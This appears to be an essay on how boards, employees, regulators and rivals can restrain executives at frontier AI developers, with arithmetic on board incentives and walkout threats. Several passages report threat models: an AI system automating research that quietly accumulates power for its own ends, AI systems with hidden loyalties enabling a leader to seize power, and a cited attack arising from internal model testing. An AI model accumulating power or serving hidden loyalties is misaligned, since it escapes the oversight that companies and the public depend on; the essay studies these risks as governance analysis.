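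For both reasons, the record of ordinary boards is probably too optimistic a guide to how AI developers' boards will behave. Boards do sometimes act on things other than returns. *Corporate Governance and Countervailing Power* (Cheffins, 2019) cites a count in which dismissals of chief executives over ethical lapses rose by 36% between 2011 and 2016, and links the rise partly to scrutiny on social media. But public pressure depends on people knowing about a problem, and they can easily miss a risk that has not yet caused harm.

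Directors with a public mission might behave differently. OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive whose company was growing fast, which ordinary boards hardly ever do. A mission should also reduce the bargaining power that an executive gets from commercial success. Suppose he is 2 points better than his likely successor at making money and 1 point worse at managing danger. Directors who give danger a weight of *w* and money a weight of 1 − *w* will prefer the successor if

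*w* > 2 × (1 − *w*),

or in other words if *w* is above two-thirds. Directors who care about the two equally will keep him.

Even directors who care enough about safety have to know that the chief executive is worse at managing danger than someone else would be. Companies report profits every quarter, but they have no equivalent measure of safety, and no activist fund makes money by investigating it. The chief executive can also argue that the mission requires the company to stay ahead of less careful rivals. That may be true, but part-time directors are badly placed to judge.

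### What directors can find out

Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors help least at companies that outsiders struggle to understand. AI developers pose a further difficulty because they use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that released models attract public scrutiny, and that companies often make improvements in response, while internal use attracts no such scrutiny. Drug companies, by contrast, must give the American regulator detailed protocols and results before and during trials.

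*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes what could go wrong out of sight when a system automates AI research. The system might speed up progress beyond what the company or the government had prepared for, or quietly accumulate power for its own ends. Either could happen too fast for anybody to respond. These scenarios are hypothetical, but the attack on Hugging Face did come from OpenAI's internal testing.

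The amount of activity is also far beyond what a director can read. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A director who spent one minute on each blocked action would need about 355 hours. At seventeen hours a month, the estimate for directors of the largest multinationals, this review would take nearly 21 months, and it would leave out every harmful action that the screening missed.

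The pace of work at AI developers is also a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Anthropic's software engineers submitted five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. If the growth was steady, the number of changes more than doubled between one quarterly board meeting and the next.

The directors Mace described did not know what the president knew. Directors of an AI company may lack information that nobody at the company has, as happened at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face, and even a candid chief executive could not give it to them.

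In one respect, though, AI developers should be easier to supervise, because their agents leave records, whereas anyone checking what happened at one of Mace's companies had to rely on memories and memos. In a report on its own workforce, Anthropic even called private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that internal auditors might read these records. They work for a company but examine its controls independently of the people who run them, and they could strengthen the board's oversight by checking models, wider systems and the company's governance. The paper leaves open whether developers should employ these auditors or hire them from outside, since the work is technically difficult and requires both access to secrets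 and independence. An auditor who reports straight to the directors would still probably help them more than another eminent director would.

### Staff who could leave

Employees can sometimes restrain a chief executive when directors cannot. Brookings' *Researchers united* explains that AI researchers have unusual influence because companies cannot quickly find more of them. A doctorate takes years, and the best researchers often have rare knowledge of huge computing clusters. Researchers also tend to hear more criticism than their leaders do and have less ego at stake in changing their minds. Departures interrupt research and unsettle the people who stay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

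Some employees have begun to use this influence. In 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting the limits that Anthropic had set in a dispute with the US Department of War (*AI safety has 12 months left*). Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionize, the first at a frontier AI company to do so, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) proposes helping AI workers reflect on their companies' power and, if they think it necessary, resist it.

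However, employees do not reliably support oversight. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring back their chief executive.

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this kind of restraint. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, leak the plan or walk out. If AI systems can do their work, the leader no longer needs their cooperation. The paper warns of systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

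Their main subject is the overthrow of governments, which is much harder than dominating a board. But the argument also works inside a company. Suppose a walkout would cost a company *L*, AI could replace a fraction *a* of the lost work, and the chief executive's disputed plan is worth *B* to the company. The threat to leave should deter a chief executive who cares about the company's value if

(1 − *a*) × *L* > *B*.

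If the walkout would cost $20 billion and the plan is worth $5 billion, the threat works until AI can replace three-quarters of the work.

This outcome could happen without anyone intending it. *The main impact from automated AI production* notes that a company might let its researchers go simply because AI is cheaper and people slow it down. The company might instead keep them out of loyalty, caution or concern about losing human oversight.

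AI already does a large part of the work at Anthropic. KSL reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Headlines about another Anthropic report give different figures for Claude's share of the company's code: TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Claude's code was roughly equal in quality to human code. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

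These figures do not show that the staff have lost their leverage. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck. When an engineer who directs eight agents quits, the agents' work stops too, at least until somebody else takes them over. In the formula, *L* can rise along with *a*, so for a while each remaining employee may become harder to lose. Anthropic also has more employees than ever, over 3,500.

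But only the people in a bottleneck gain leverage from it. If a company comes to depend on fifty people instead of a thousand, the chief executive can choose fifty who agree with him, or pay them enough to stay. Newcomers seem likely to lose out first. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Junior employees were never the hardest to replace, so this drop is only weak evidence about the leverage of senior ones.

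Another objection is that the power may pass to the AI. *Machine organizations* argues that OpenAI's employees hold most of the power there because they can stop working, and that replacing them would transfer this power to the model. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that a leader who seized power with AI would have to trust it, and could not easily use people to control it. This gives a prudent chief executive a selfish reason to keep human employees. Training also matters, because models that refuse improper orders from everybody, including the chief executive, could preserve some of the restraint that employees now provide.

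Automation could even help a board. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because they faced running a company with hardly any staff. If AI could have done most of the staff's work, they might have held out. When employees lose leverage, whoever controls the models and the computers therefore benefits. The board has the legal right to that control, but the chief executive's subordinates hold the passwords. Unless the directors settle in advance who would have access during a dispute, the chief executive will probably benefit more than they will.

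### Regulators, witnesses and rivals

Pressure from outside a company may make executives behave well even when the board is weak. Cheffins mostly credits unions and the government for how rarely executives misbehaved in the 1950s and 1960s. Regulation directly affected about a quarter of the economy at the time. A 1964 management textbook compared bankers to elevator operators, whose machinery limits their choices, and other executives to ship captains.

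The threat of intervention could be enough. In 1962 the leading steel companies raised prices soon after the industry narrowly avoided a strike without raising wages. President Kennedy had no formal power to set steel prices, but he publicly denounced the companies, and his officials announced plans to investigate price-fixing and to move defense purchases to companies that had not raised prices. The companies then withdrew the increases.

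Cheffins's history shows that weak boards need not lead to scandal, but it is less reassuring about harm to outsiders. The economy was booming in the decades he covers, and booms tend to hide misconduct. Tobacco companies spent those same decades disputing the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. The restraints he describes mostly made executives cautious and honest with investors.

At AI companies, state attorneys general have come closest to playing Kennedy's role. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California gave the company's safety committee the power to stop releases, a power few boards have. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects OpenAI's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But the attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI had begun as a charity, unlike Meta and SpaceX, and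 wanted to restructure. California's lawsuit of November 2026 could matter for more companies, because the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance do not apply only to charities.

Disclosure was another mid-century check on executives. Securities law forced them to do business in public, and one writer of the time remarked that "a goldfish has got to be good". SpaceX and Anthropic are now subject to similar rules because they have listed their shares, but those rules exist to inform investors.

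California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, directly addresses the dangers of AI. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives the state some of the information governments lack about internal models, though the developers write the summaries themselves. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

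The act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. This may be the most useful provision for a board that learns of problems late, because it requires a source of information other than the chief executive. But it depends on an employee noticing the problem, and fewer people will be in a position to do so as AI agents take over more of the work.

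*Organized labor* is much weaker than it was. Unions represented 35% of American workers at their peak in 1954 but only 6.5% of private-sector workers in 2017, and Cheffins doubted that they would recover, especially in technology. The historian Alfred Chandler thought that even when unions were strong, they directly affected decisions about wages, hiring, firing and working conditions, but not the allocation of resources. AI researchers can influence more than those decisions while they remain scarce, even without a union.

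Competition was a secondary check on executives in the 1950s, when a few companies dominated many industries. It became stronger later, and it disciplines executives who let a business decline. It does less to restrain an executive who moves too fast, because companies that delay can lose ground to rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, so rivalry does not rule out caution. But it puts a cautious company at a disadvantage, and a chief executive can use that to persuade his directors not to slow down.

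Rivals can also push each other toward openness. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected behavior by its models, and disclosed six cases. The next day, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude does, and promised regular updates. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) expresses hope for more such disclosures, and argues that the first laboratory to publish how it makes decisions would set a standard for judging the others without revealing much about its technology. But each company still chooses what to reveal, and an agreement among the leading laboratories would not bind developers that had not signed it.
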